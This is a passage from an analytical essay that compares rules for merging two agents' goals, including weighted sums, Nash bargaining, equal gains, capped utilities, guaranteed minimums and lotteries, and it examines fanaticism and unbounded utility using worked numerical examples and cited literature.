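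In the comments, Wei Dai objects that this can heavily favour a party with diminishing returns. In his example, Alice and Bob own one unit each. Alice's utility is linear. Bob's is also linear up to one unit, but he gains only 0.1 more from the next 0.9 units and nothing after that. Control over Alice's unit would add only 0.1 to Bob's utility, so the rule multiplies his utility by ten, and he ends up with 1.9 of the two units. The post's author confirms the calculation.

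B would benefit in the same way. If B and L each start with 500,000 units, the proposed rule gives B about 707,000, although B was already at 0.999998 of its ceiling. L loses about 207,000 units. If the rule permitted only deals that leave nobody worse off, both would keep what they have.

The post's author replies that an agent who doesn't know whom it will meet should accept some losing deals in exchange for a larger expected gain overall. Pivato proves a more precise result of this kind for 0-1 scaling with a disagreement point. Among rules that ignore the parties' original scales, this one is best for someone who expects a long series of random bargaining problems and is equally likely to be on either side of each.

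But L knows that its utility is linear, so it has no reason to expect to be in B's position half the time. Another commenter on the post notes that most agents have a rough idea of how they compare with their likely trading partners, and that agents under the proposed rule would start modifying their utility functions to attract transfers.

Pivato's other defence of 0-1 scaling assumes someone who is indifferent between one party getting everything and the other getting everything. He considers this reasonable for a neutral arbitrator but unrealistic for the bargainers. An arbitrator with power over both B and L could impose 0-1 scaling or any other rule. Without such an arbitrator, L has no reason to accept a scale that makes it give up more than its bargaining position requires.

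Suppose that without a deal, the two sides fight a war that each has an even chance of winning. Nash bargaining gives B 999 units, but B asks for equal variance, which would give it 16,990. L would still prefer this to war, since it would keep about 983,000 units rather than an expected 500,000. But the change is worth less than 0.001 to B, so B would risk at most a 0.2 percent chance of war to get it, while L would risk up to 3.2 percent to avoid it. By Zeuthen's reasoning, B should give way.

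## What happens when the merged agent can gamble?

As long as the merged agent only divides resources, B keeps its 9 units and its utility of 0.9 (with w = 100) no matter how much L gains. Gambles are more dangerous for B because it can lose the units it already has.

### One gamble over everything

Suppose the merged agent has a million units and can gamble them all. With probability p it ends up with a billion units. Otherwise it loses everything, and both parties get nothing. The gamble might be a war against a neighbour who would take everything if it won, so the agent can't risk only part of its resources.

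If the merged agent declines, the weighted sum is 100 × 0.9 + 999,991 = 1,000,081. If it accepts and wins, B still gets 9 units and the sum is 1,000,000,081. The merged agent therefore accepts whenever p is above about 0.10001 percent, which is almost exactly the 0.1 percent threshold L would use on its own. If B owned all million units, it would require a 99.9999 percent chance of success.

At p = 0.2 percent, the gamble doubles L's expected utility to about two million and reduces B's from 0.9 to 0.0018. B's loss lowers the sum by only about 90.

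Nash bargaining implies a weight of 1,000,001, which barely helps. This weight makes the two parties' terms in the sum equal, so the agent has about twice as much to lose as L alone would. The required chance of success rises only to about 0.2 percent, even though the weight is 10,000 times larger.

Gambles with better odds can do the same damage if the agent takes enough of them. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them, the chance that the ticket works is less than one in 10²¹.

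The steps can be much smaller. Suppose the merged agent can repeatedly increase its resources by 1 percent at a 0.1 percent risk of losing everything. It accepts every time, whichever of the two weights is used. If it survives 693 steps, it will have about 988 million units, but its chance of surviving that long is only about 50 percent. With w = 100, B's expected utility has then fallen from 0.9 to 0.45, and B has gained nothing in return.

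### Why no finite weight is enough

A larger weight makes the merged agent more careful, but it can't rule out every bad gamble. Declining is worth at most w + R, because B's term never exceeds w and L's never exceeds R. If the prize is R′ units, accepting is worth at least pR′, because the agent could give the whole prize to L. So the agent accepts whenever

R′ > (w + R)/p.

If w is finite and p is above zero, the right side is finite, so some prize exceeds it. With w = 100 and a one in a trillion chance of winning, a prize of just over 10¹⁸ units is enough. With w = 2.5 × 10¹¹, the weight that gives B half of the million units, the prize has to be about 2.5 × 10²³ units.

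Beckstead and Thomas call a theory "reckless" if following it means giving up any certain payoff, however good, for an arbitrarily small chance of some larger finite one. They show that someone who maximises expected value is reckless exactly when they place no upper bound on value. Other philosophers use the word "fanaticism", which Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, defines as the view that a minute probability of a large enough benefit can be better than any good outcome. Beckstead and Thomas also argue that a person who has any confidence in a reckless moral view, and weighs moral views by expected utility, must be reckless too. The merged agent is in the same position, because it gives L's goal a positive weight.

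The argument depends on prizes having no limit. If the parties knew that no gamble could bring in more than a billion units, they could set w at a billion. The agent would then gamble only if the chance of success were at least about 50 percent, and B would get about 31,600 of the million units. To raise that threshold to 99 percent, they would have to set w at about 10¹¹, and B would get about 316,000 units. But they would have to know the largest possible prize in advance, and such a large weight would also make the agent sacrifice much of L's utility for trivial gains to B.

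An infinite weight would protect B from every prize, but only by giving its goal absolute priority. The agent would sacrifice any amount of L's utility for any gain to B. Since B's utility always rises slightly with another unit, B would get all million units and L would get nothing, so L would never agree. (A rule could instead give B priority only up to a guaranteed minimum.)

### Setting B's units aside

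B is much safer if the merged agent can gamble with part of its resources. Suppose it can stake as many units as it likes on a single draw. If the draw succeeds, each staked unit becomes 1,000. If it fails, the agent loses only the units it staked.

With w = 100 and p = 0.2 percent, the agent keeps about 6 units and stakes the rest. If the gamble fails, B gets the 6 units. If it succeeds, B gets 9 as usual. B's expected utility is about 0.86, compared with 0.0018 when the agent had to stake everything, and the reserve lowers L's expected two million units by only about 12. (The agent keeps 6 units rather than 9 because a staked unit is worth an average of 2 to L, which makes B's units more expensive.)

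A gamble with better odds can be worse for B. If p is 10 percent, each staked unit returns 100 on average, while keeping one unit for B would add less than 90 to the expected sum, so the agent keeps nothing and B's expected utility is 0.09. With the Nash-implied weight, the agent would keep about 94 units and B's expected utility would be 0.99, though a large enough prize per unit would overcome that weight too. Dividing the gamble protects B only while the average return on a staked unit is well below w.

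Few opportunities multiply an agent's whole fortune a hundredfold on average, so the main danger comes from gambles that the agent can't take with only part of its resources. Examples are a war for survival and a physics experiment that might cause the vacuum collapse in Alexander's story, which would reach any reserve. Sometimes the agent could create a safe reserve but wouldn't find it worthwhile. When w = 100, protecting B completely adds at most about 90 to the sum. If hiding a reserve from the enemy took 50 units, and each was worth 2 to L in a war with a 0.2 percent chance of success, the reserve would take away 100 from L, so the agent would go to war without one.

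### Gambling under Nash bargaining

So far, Nash bargaining has only set a weight. The merged agent could instead use it to make the whole choice, by comparing the product of the parties' expected utilities with and without the gamble. Suppose again that both parties get nothing if they fail to agree.

Declining gives a product of about 0.999 × 999,001, or 998,000. Accepting multiplies both parties' expected utilities by p, so with a prize of a billion units the product is about p² × 999,937,000. The agent therefore accepts only if p is above about 3.2 percent. This threshold is much higher than for a weighted sum because the product depends on proportional changes. If B's expected utility falls to about 1/32 of what it was, L's has to become about 32 times as large to compensate.

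But a large enough prize still overcomes this. The table shows the smallest chance of success that the merged agent would accept if it had to stake everything.

| Prize (units) | w = 100 | w = 1,000,001 | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁹ | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 32 |
| 10¹² | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10¹⁸ | 1 in 1 trillion | 1 in 500 billion | 1 in 1 million |

Both thresholds approach zero as the prize grows. Making the prize a million times larger lowers the threshold for a weighted sum by a factor of a million and the Nash threshold by a factor of about a thousand.

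These thresholds assume that the agent must either accept or decline. If it can toss a weighted coin instead, it starts to gamble well below them, but B loses less. At p = 1 percent, an agent that had to choose outright would decline, while one with a coin gambles about 45 percent of the time, which gives B an expected utility of about 0.55 and L about five million. However large the prize, the probability of gambling on a tiny chance never rises much above one half, so B keeps about half of its expected utility. This follows from the guarantee that each party gets at least half of its largest possible gain.

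Even so, B has about an even chance of losing everything. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt criticise Nash's rule because its caution applies only to expected utilities. The rule ranks a safe compromise and a coin toss between triumph and disaster equally if every party assigns them the same expected utility.

The guarantee also covers only one bargain. If the agent applied the rule separately to ten such gambles, its chance of getting through all of them would be about one in a thousand. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a similar problem for a person, Jenny, who is split equally between two moral theories. She must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give money to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help homeless people. Each theory gives much more weight to one choice than the other. If Jenny takes the choices separately, under Nash's rule she tosses a fair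 coin for each. If she takes them together, the rule gives a compromise in which each theory decides the choice to which it gives more weight. But neither a person nor a merged agent could consider every decision they will ever make at once.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that Nash bargaining is "somewhat more resistant" to fanaticism than maximising a weighted sum, but not immune. In one of their examples, Heiyau is almost sure that insects are not sentient, but because there are about 10¹⁹ of them, she still devotes nearly all her time and money to reducing their suffering. Under Nash's rule, whether such an unlikely concern can dominate depends heavily on the disagreement point, which is the outcome if the parties fail to agree. A party does worst when that outcome would be far worse for it than even the option it dislikes.

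B has a fairly strong bargaining position when its disagreement point is zero. If the agent can toss coins, it commits to the gamble outright only when p is above about 50 percent. But suppose that without a deal B's planet would become a place of torment, which B values at −10. Losing the gamble would leave B at 0, still far better than no deal, so the agent accepts the gamble outright once p is above about 0.11 percent, whether or not it can toss coins.

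It is not obvious that the parties should want to avoid fanaticism no matter what they give up to do so. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt leave open whether it is a fault at all. They tentatively prefer one version of the weighted sum to Nash's rule for people who are unsure about morality, and they consider fanaticism the most plausible reason to disagree.

### Is an unbounded utility function coherent?

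Every threshold in the table approaches zero because L's utility has no ceiling. Some philosophers and AI researchers think no rational agent could have such a utility function, in which case L could not exist as described.

In 1999 the philosopher Vann McGee argued that an agent with unbounded utility would accept a series of bets that together guarantee a loss. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) gives a version with numbers. Someone offers an endless list of bets on how many tosses a fair coin will take to land tails. The table shows what the first four bets would pay L, in units.

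| | Tails on toss 1 | Tails on toss 2 | Tails on toss 3 | Tails on toss 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +3 | | | |
| Bet 2 | −4 | +9 | | |
| Bet 3 | | −10 | +21 | |
| Bet 4 | | | −22 | +45 |

Each bet is favourable on its own. Bet 2, for example, has a one-half chance of losing 4 and a one-quarter chance of winning 9, for an average gain of 0.25. But if L accepts all of them, it loses exactly one unit no matter which toss is the first to land tails. If it is the second toss, L wins 9 on bet 2 and loses 10 on bet 3. If the coin never lands tails, which has probability zero, L loses one unit on bet 1.

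An agent with a bounded utility function avoids this problem, because the bets eventually require gains larger than its bound allows. Replacing L with an agent that has diminishing returns would not be enough. Yudkowsky points out in *Trust in Bayes*, his restatement of the argument, that utility only has to grow without bound for the argument to work. It doesn't have to be linear in anything or infinite for any outcome.

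Arntzenius and colleagues reply that the trouble comes from the infinite number of bets. In one of their examples, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve. She may eat as many as she likes, but if she takes infinitely many, she must leave the Garden of Eden. One more piece never changes whether she has taken infinitely many, so she does better to take it whatever else she takes. If she reasons this way about every piece, she loses the Garden. Eve should instead choose among whole sets of pieces. L should likewise choose among whole sets of bets, and any finite set is a good deal.

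If the offers come one at a time, an agent may still accept them all because it can't commit to stopping. Arntzenius and colleagues consider such an agent unlucky rather than irrational. Agents that can merge can presumably also make such commitments, so McGee's bets probably don't threaten them much.

McGee admits that nobody can make infinitely many bets. In a passage quoted in *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, a forum post in favour of bounded utility, he says it would still be surprising if rationality worked only for finitely many choices. A commenter on the post compares the bets to the series −1 + 2 − 3 + 4 − …, whose total seems to be either positive or negative infinity depending on how you group the terms. Mathematicians conclude that some series have no sum, not that there must be a largest number.

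Paul Christiano's *impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (2022) gives an argument that needs only one lottery. Suppose L has a ticket with a one-half chance of nothing, a one-quarter chance of 1 unit, a one-eighth chance of 3 units, a one-sixteenth chance of 9 units, and so on. Someone offers to replace each prize with a coin toss. Nothing becomes a toss between nothing and 1 unit, 1 unit becomes a toss between nothing and 3, 3 units become a toss between nothing and 9, and so on. L prefers each toss to the prize it replaces.

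But the new ticket is the same as the old one. It has a one quarter chance of paying 1 unit, a one eighth chance of paying 3, and still a one half chance of paying nothing. If improving every part of a lottery improves the whole, then L prefers this ticket to itself. Christiano's proof assumes only that the agent has a sequence of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the last, and not that it has a utility function. If there are also outcomes that get worse without limit, he can divide a single lottery either into parts that are all better than a given outcome or into parts that are all worse.

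Christiano says the easiest solution is to give up unbounded utility, but adds that people may not be free to choose what they care about. He also considers alternatives such as ignoring small probabilities, treating infinitely good prospects as impossible to compare, and no longer using probabilities to represent uncertainty.

Several commenters prefer to restrict which lotteries an agent can believe in. A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* imagines someone who values each planet equally and thinks the universe has one planet with probability 1/2, two with probability 1/4, and so on. This person's utility has no ceiling, but the expected number of planets is two. The paradoxical tickets never arise if enormous outcomes are always unlikely enough. The post's author objects that this requires a strange prejudice against large numbers. Christiano thinks his own beliefs about how many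 happy people might exist already resemble the paradoxical lottery.

Even if this restriction works, it doesn't protect B. The gamble for a billion units has only two outcomes and finite expected utilities, so an agent can accept it without running into any of these paradoxes.

### The price of a ceiling

Putting a ceiling on utility has drawbacks too. Beckstead and Thomas show that anyone who avoids recklessness must either have circular preferences or be "timid", meaning they would sometimes pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk.

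Suppose 10¹⁰ years of happy life would bring someone very close to their ceiling. They can choose between two bets on a fair coin. The first gives 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If the extra second matters more than the remaining distance to the ceiling, they should choose the first bet. Beckstead and Thomas find this implausibly cautious.

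A ceiling also doesn't stop an agent from betting on long shots. In another of their examples, the people of a utopia have good evidence that their past was equally happy, but can't rule out that someone falsified the records. They can either help everyone alive if the records are true, or help only a few people if the records are false. If the records are true, the world is already so close to the ceiling that helping everyone adds almost nothing. They may therefore do better to bet that the records are false.

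Suppose B believes it has 999 units but thinks there is a 1 percent chance that it has none. It can choose either to get 1,000 more units if its belief is true or to get one unit if its belief is false. The first option adds about 0.0005 to its expected utility and the second adds 0.005, so B chooses the second.

Beckstead and Thomas don't think recklessness is any easier to accept. They construct a lottery that a reckless agent must prefer to each of its possible prizes. They also show that, under weak assumptions, a reckless agent prefers any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any guaranteed finite payoff. If L thought there was even a one in a trillion chance of gaining infinite resources, the merged agent would stake everything on it, whatever finite weight B had.

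One response is to abandon the theory in such cases. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge* (2024), a blog post inspired by Beckstead and Thomas's paper, argues that people can sometimes violate formal decision theory without being irrational, as they did for most of history. A person can stop trading with the devil, but a merged agent that maximises a weighted sum would keep trading unless its designers had told it when to stop.

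### A ceiling out of reach

Suppose the critics of unbounded utility are right, and L must have a ceiling. We can give it one by changing its utility from y, the number of units it gets, to

C · y/(y + C).

This is almost equal to y while y is much smaller than C, and levels off at C as y grows. It has the same shape as B's utility curve, but a much higher ceiling and a much larger s.

Now the merged agent refuses some gambles whatever the prize, because no prize is worth more than C to L. The table shows how likely success must be for the agent to accept a gamble when w = 100 and it has to stake all million units.

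| L's ceiling (C) | Prize of a billion units | Any prize, however large |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | no minimum |
| 10³⁰ | 0.1% | 10⁻²² % |
| 1 billion | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 10 million | 9.2% | 9.1% |
| 1 million | 50% | 50% |

With a ceiling of 10³⁰, L is no longer reckless in Beckstead and Thomas's sense, but the agent still accepts the gamble for a billion units at the same odds. A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* says that a ceiling this high is "indistinguishable from unbounded in the practical realm". Lowering the ceiling to the size of the prize only doubles the chance of success the agent requires. The agent requires roughly even odds only if L's ceiling is about a million units, which is so low that what the agent already owns brings L halfway to it.

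## Do rules other than a weighted sum work better?

In a weighted sum with any finite weight, B has no say over new resources once it has its few units, and a large enough prize can make the merged agent gamble those units away. The parties could instead combine their goals in another way. We can judge each alternative by whether B keeps its influence as R grows, whether the agent respects the parties' shared preferences about gambles, whether the result depends on arbitrary units, and whether L would agree to it.

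### Equal gains

The egalitarian rule gives both parties the same gain over the disagreement point and makes that gain as large as possible. In *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (1977), Kalai studied a wider family of rules that keep the parties' gains in a fixed ratio. The economist Ismail Saglam traces the egalitarian rule to the philosopher John Rawls.

The parties need a common unit to compare their gains. Suppose they count 100 units of resources as one unit of L's utility, and both get nothing without a deal. B's utility can't exceed 1, and because the gains must be equal, L's can't either. L therefore gets about 100 units of resources, and B gets the other 999,900. If R grows to a billion, L still gets about 100 units.

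This reverses the dominance, but it is very wasteful. The last 998,901 of B's 999,900 units raise its utility by only 0.001. If L had them instead, it would have about 10,000 times as many units.

The result also depends on the common unit. If a million units of resources count as one unit of L's utility, B gets about 999 units. If ten million do, B gets only 0.11 units, which gives it a utility of 0.1. *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) distinguishes two views of the numbers in a bargaining problem. Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule are based on the view that the numbers have no meaning in themselves, while the egalitarian rule and the sum are based on the view that they measure something concrete, such as willingness to pay.

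Even with an agreed unit, equality can mean different things. An "equal-loss" rule makes both parties fall short of their best possible outcomes by the same amount. If 100 units again count as one unit of L's utility, this rule gives B about 9.5 units, however large R is.

Equal gains have the advantage that neither party ends up worse off when more options become available. The parties can also settle a small problem first and use the result as the disagreement point for a larger one without changing the final outcome, so B's total no longer depends on how the resources are batched. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *Gradual Negotiations and Proportional Solutions*, credits both conditions to Kalai.

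A variant of the rule avoids some waste by first raising the lower utility as far as possible, then raising the other if this doesn't reduce the first. With B's usual curve, the result is the same. But if B's curve went completely flat at 999 units, which would change its utility by less than 0.001, B would get 999 units instead of 999,900, because L could have the rest without lowering B's utility. Rachmilevitch notes that this variant lacks continuity, so a tiny change in the problem can produce a large change in the result.

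L would have little reason to accept equal gains. If the alternative is a war that each side has an even chance of winning, and 100 units count as one unit of L's utility, equal gains would give L about 500,050 units, only 50 more than it would expect from fighting. Nash bargaining would give it 999,001.

### Between the sum and the minimum

The sum, the Nash product and the minimum belong to one family of rules, which Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, take from the economist Hervé Moulin. A number α sets how strongly the rule avoids inequality. In the standard form, the agent maximises the sum of u^(1−α)/(1−α) over the parties, where u is each party's utility. When α is 1, the agent instead maximises the sum of the logarithms of the utilities, which is equivalent to maximising the product of the utilities.

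The table shows what B gets if 100 units of resources count as one unit of L's utility.

| α | Units to B (R = 1 million) | B's share | B's share (R = 1 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (sum) | 9 | 0.0009% | almost 0% |
| 1 (product) | 999 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 2 | 90,909 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 3 | about 812,000 | 81% | 99.8% |
| ∞ (minimum) | 999,900 | 99.99% | almost 100% |

When α is 2, B keeps a fixed share of whatever the agent acquires. As R grows, B's share shrinks towards zero if α is smaller than 2, and L's share shrinks towards zero if α is larger. This threshold depends on the shape of B's utility curve. If B's utility were 1 − e^(−x), its share would shrink for every finite α. The size of the fixed share also depends on the common unit. If 10,000 units counted as one unit of L's utility, B would keep 1 percent instead of 9.1 percent. Only the product gives the same result whatever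 the unit.

### Capping the open-ended goal

The parties could keep the sum but replace L's utility with a function that levels off. For example, the agent could value L's y units at y/(y + S), where S sets how quickly the function flattens. With S = 10,000 and equal weights, B gets the first 99 units and then one of every 101 that follow. B therefore gets about 9,999 of the million units, or 1 percent, and its share stays close to 1 percent as R grows.

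Here L values every unit equally, whereas in the previous section it had a ceiling. The merged agent now imposes the cap, which overrides L's attitude to risk. Suppose a coin toss would turn L's 990,001 units into either a hundred million or nothing, and give B one extra unit either way. Both parties want the agent to accept. But L's capped utility is already 0.99 and can never exceed 1, so the agent declines, and would do so even if the prize were a trillion times larger. This violates Harsanyi's requirement that the merged agent go along with what every party prefers.

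S is arbitrary too. With S = 1, B gets half of the resources, and with S = 1,000,000 it gets about 0.2 percent. L might accept a cap if it expected few opportunities to gamble, since 990,001 units are much better than an even chance of winning a war. If it expected many, a cap would rule out most of what it hoped to gain.

### The product as a permanent goal

Nash's rule selects one agreement, but the parties could also make the product of their gains the merged agent's permanent goal. They would have to write the old disagreement point into the agent, because gains are measured from that point.

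Maximising the product of gains requires care, because two losses multiply to a positive number. If the disagreement point is an even chance of winning a war, the best division gives B a gain of 0.499 and L a gain of 499,001, for a product of about 249,001. Destroying all million units gives B a loss of 0.5 and L a loss of 500,000, for a product of 250,000, so an agent that simply maximised the product would destroy everything. Nash considers only deals that leave both parties at least as well off as no deal, and the agent would need the same restriction.

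When outcomes are uncertain, the agent could maximise either the expected product or the product of the expected utilities, and these can favour different plans. Suppose the disagreement point is zero and the agent must choose between two plans. The first has a 30 percent chance of producing a million units to divide between the parties, and otherwise produces nothing. The second is a coin toss that gives a million units to either B or L. The coin toss gives each party a higher expected utility (0.5 instead of 0.3 for B, and 500,000 instead of about 300,000 for L). But it always leaves one party with nothing, so its expected product is zero. An agent that maximises the expected product chooses the first plan, even though both parties prefer the coin toss.

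Maximising the expected product doesn't protect B from gambles either. An agent that does so will trade its million units for a gamble that pays a billion or nothing if the chance of success is at least 0.1 percent, as will an agent that maximises a weighted sum with w = 100. An agent that maximises the product of expected utilities requires a chance of at least 3.2 percent.

The product of expected utilities also preserves any preference that both parties share, but it violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition. Under that condition, an agent that prefers declining a gamble to accepting it should also prefer declining to a coin toss between the two. But when the gamble for a billion units has a 1 percent chance of success, the merged agent prefers declining to accepting and prefers the coin toss to declining, because the toss greatly improves L's expected outcome.

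If the coin comes up for gambling, the agent faces its original choice again, and would rather decline or toss again than gamble. If nothing stops it from tossing until the coin comes up for declining, it will never gamble, and L loses the benefit that made the coin toss attractive.

The agent could avoid this by committing to a complete policy at the start. But by Critch's theorem, a Pareto optimal policy maximises some weighted sum, so the parties would again be using a weighted sum. Pivato cites Roger Myerson's related 1981 proof that the sum is the only bargaining rule with a certain "time independence" when the parties face a lottery over future bargaining problems.

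### Which compromise do people prefer?

Moore and colleagues tested whether people judge compromises by the sum or the product. They recruited American adults online and asked them to imagine that their local health department wanted advice on three proposals affecting three equally large groups. In one scenario, the proposals would reduce the average cost of a medical visit by these amounts.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
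|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal 1 | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Proposal 2 | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Proposal 3 | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

Participants had to choose the proposal that was the "best compromise". The sum favours the second proposal and the product favours the third. In other versions, the proposals shortened waiting or travel times, or lengthened lives.

Moore and colleagues generated 19,657 scenarios in which every benefit was 1, 51 or 101. The two rules disagreed in 162 of them, and the main experiment used 18 of these. Some participants saw a bar chart in which the proposal with the largest sum covered the largest area. Others saw a three-dimensional chart in which the proposal with the largest product had the largest volume. Each combination of charts received 216 responses.

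| Charts shown | Chose the product's favourite | Chose the sum's favourite |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 17% |
| Area | 76% | 12% |
| Volume | 67% | 18% |
| Both | 73% | 11% |

Random guessing would give 33 percent in each column. The product won every time, even when participants saw only the chart that should have favoured the sum. When the rules gave different answers, participants also preferred the product to the minimum and to a sum with a penalty for inequality. With a moderate penalty, though, the penalised sum and the product gave the same answer in every scenario tested, so the experiment couldn't distinguish them.

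The participants are a reason for caution, because only 646 of 3,239 applicants passed the chart-reading test. Also, when the same proposal had both the highest sum and the highest product, participants without charts chose it in only 42 percent of responses, which suggests that many people found the numbers alone hard to follow.

Moore and colleagues point out that maximising a product is the same as maximising a sum of logarithms, so participants may have been adding up welfare after all, while assuming that the first $50 off a medical bill helps a group more than the next $50. That assumption wouldn't carry over to merging agents, because B's and L's utility functions already include whatever diminishing returns they have. The participants were also onlookers judging outcomes without risk, so we can't infer from their answers what a party like L would accept.

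Moore and colleagues gave the same task to language models. When one option had the highest product and another had the highest sum, GPT-4 chose the one with the highest product 83 to 93 percent of the time and never chose the one with the highest sum. But when the same option had both, GPT-4 chose it only 40 to 65 percent of the time, so it was probably not following either rule consistently.

Sydney Levine, one of the experimenters, later helped develop a proposal for AI systems that treats the Nash product as an ideal. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), an AI system can estimate what the people it affects would agree to in several ways, such as applying a simple rule, simulating a negotiation, or asking them. It chooses the method that gives the highest value when a penalty for the resources the method uses is subtracted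 from the expected product of everyone's gains.

The expectation in this formula covers uncertainty about what people want. If a designer also used it for risky outcomes, the system could go against preferences that everyone shares, as in the 30 percent example. Subtracting a cost also makes the units matter again. Multiplying one person's utilities by ten makes the product ten times as large relative to the cost, so the system may deliberate more. Levine and colleagues call the formula one of several possible ways to express their idea.

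They also suggest a shortcut for cases where full bargaining would take too many resources: negotiate how much weight each party's welfare gets, then maximise expected utility. For B and L, this would be the weighted sum again.

Separately trained AI systems may not follow the same rule, whatever people prefer. Stastny and colleagues developed systems that can switch between rules depending on how the other party behaves, which led to significantly more cooperation in their experiments. But a system that adapts easily gives others a reason to insist on whichever rule suits them. Stastny and colleagues conclude that there is a basic trade-off between cooperating reliably and being hard to exploit.

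### A guaranteed minimum

The merged agent could secure a minimum for B and devote everything else to L. Guaranteeing B a utility of 0.99 takes 99 units of resources, and 0.999 takes 999, however large R becomes. The parties don't need a common unit of utility, because they can define the minimum by B's own preferences, for example as an outcome that B likes as much as a 99 percent chance of its best one. B gets no say over resources beyond the minimum, but they would add little to its utility.

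But the agent can never be certain that B's minimum will be met. Suppose it sets aside 999 units for B and can assign other units as guards, and that d guards give B's store a d/(d + 1) chance of surviving. If B's minimum has absolute priority, the agent keeps adding guards, because each one makes the store slightly safer. It uses all the remaining 999,001 units as guards, and L gets nothing.

The agreement therefore has to specify a tolerable chance of failure. If the parties tolerate a 1 in 1,000 chance, the agent needs 999 guard units, and protecting B takes 0.2 percent of the resources in total. If they tolerate only a 1 in 1,000,000 chance, a million units aren't enough.

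This kind of guarantee can still conflict with what both parties want. Suppose B must have a 99.9 percent chance of a utility of at least 0.999. One plan gives B 999 units with 99.9 percent probability and nothing otherwise, for an expected utility of 0.998. Another gives B 908 units for certain, for a utility of 0.9989, and leaves L with 91 more units. Both parties prefer the second plan, but it never gives B the required 0.999, so the agent has to choose the first.

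Putting the minimum on B's expected utility avoids this conflict. An expected utility of 0.99 takes about 400 units, divided equally between B's store and its guards. The agent will then refuse any more than a 1 percent risk of leaving B with nothing, however large the prize. But it has to keep count of the risks it has already survived. If it applied the minimum afresh to each risk, a hundred separate 1 percent risks would leave B with a 37 percent chance of keeping anything.

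The parties must also choose how high to set the minimum. In *Fair and Efficient Division Among Families*, Bade and Segal-Halevi (2020) study families whose members have different tastes but must all use the same goods, much as B and L would share one agent. They prove that, under mild assumptions, some efficient division leaves every member at least as well off as if each family had received an equal share. But for B and L, an equal share would be a needlessly high minimum, because it would reserve 500,000 units for B.

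L would lose little under a minimum of 0.99 as long as the agent could keep B's units out of its gambles, but it can lose a great deal when a gamble puts everything at stake. A 1 percent chance of a billion units is worth ten million to L, about ten times what it has, and the agent would have to pass up nearly all of that gain.

### Choosing one goal by lottery

Like the paperclip and thumbtack AIs, the parties could draw lots and build an agent that pursues only the winner's goal. With even chances, B's expected utility is about 0.5 and L's is half of R, so B's influence doesn't shrink as R grows. The parties also don't need a common unit.

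But in the running example, both parties would rather divide the resources, just as they preferred a division to an evenly matched war. B would need a 99.9 percent chance of winning to do as well as it does with 999 units.

A lottery also ignores how much each party has at stake. In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) discusses a diner who is 40 percent confident that eating factory-farmed meat is seriously wrong and 60 percent confident that it is permissible. A lottery with those odds would have the diner eat the meat 60 percent of the time, even though one moral view strongly objects and the other also permits a salad. If B wants Earth intact and L wants its matter, an even draw destroys Earth half the time, even if the matter is worth only one unit to L. Lotteries are more useful when the parties can't divide what they want or compensate each other.

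### Keeping separate holdings

B and L could also decide not to merge. Plant proposes something similar for a person who is unsure about morality. The person divides their time and money among moral views in proportion to their confidence in each, and trades between the views are allowed.

In one of Plant's examples, a person has 60 percent confidence in a view on which reducing existential risk does hundreds of times as much good as reducing poverty, and 40 percent confidence in another view that favours poverty relief. Maximising a weighted sum would send all the money to reducing existential risk, even if the person had only 1 percent confidence in the first view. With separate holdings, 40 percent goes to poverty relief, because each view's share depends on the person's confidence in it and not on how much is at stake.

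Separate holdings would protect B in much the same way. Suppose B keeps 999 units and L keeps the rest. If L stakes its holdings on a 0.2 percent chance of a billion units, B still has a utility of 0.999, whereas a merged agent that staked everything would almost certainly leave B with nothing. If B wanted Earth left intact, it could offer L up to 999 units in exchange, about ten times what the merged agent with w = 100 would give up.

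The main loss from keeping owners separate is efficiency. Plant imagines two agents with their own budgets, one that favours saving lives and one that thinks Earth is overpopulated. Their spending would partly cancel out, so both might prefer to fund poverty relief together. But if the first has £1,000 and the second has £1, the first may not bother to negotiate. Separate owners have to find and agree on every such deal, while a merged agent can put each resource to its best use. Separate owners may also have to maintain separate defences, and they lose the united front that Alexander expected a merged successor to present.

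B also needs to be able to protect its holdings. Plant thinks a stronger view would usually not overpower a weaker one, because it might want the weaker one's cooperation later. But L may never need anything from B, and if L's gambles succeed and it acquires a billion units, B could hardly defend itself. Even then, taking B's 999 units would be worth at most 999 to L, so L should leave B alone if it would lose more than that by attacking.

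Some gambles also threaten everyone, such as an experiment that might cause vacuum collapse. A merged agent gives at least some weight to B's losses in such a gamble. L alone would ignore them unless B could pay or threaten it.

The table sets these options against the four tests, with the weighted sum for comparison.

| Rule | B's influence as R grows | Respects shared preferences about gambles | Depends on arbitrary units | Would L agree? |
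|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum with fixed w | None once B has its few units | Yes | Yes, unless bargaining sets w | Yes, if w is modest |
| Equal gains | B gets nearly everything once R far exceeds the common unit | Yes, if the agent compares expected gains | Yes | Unlikely |
| Capped L | B keeps a fixed share | No | Yes | Only if it expects few gambles |
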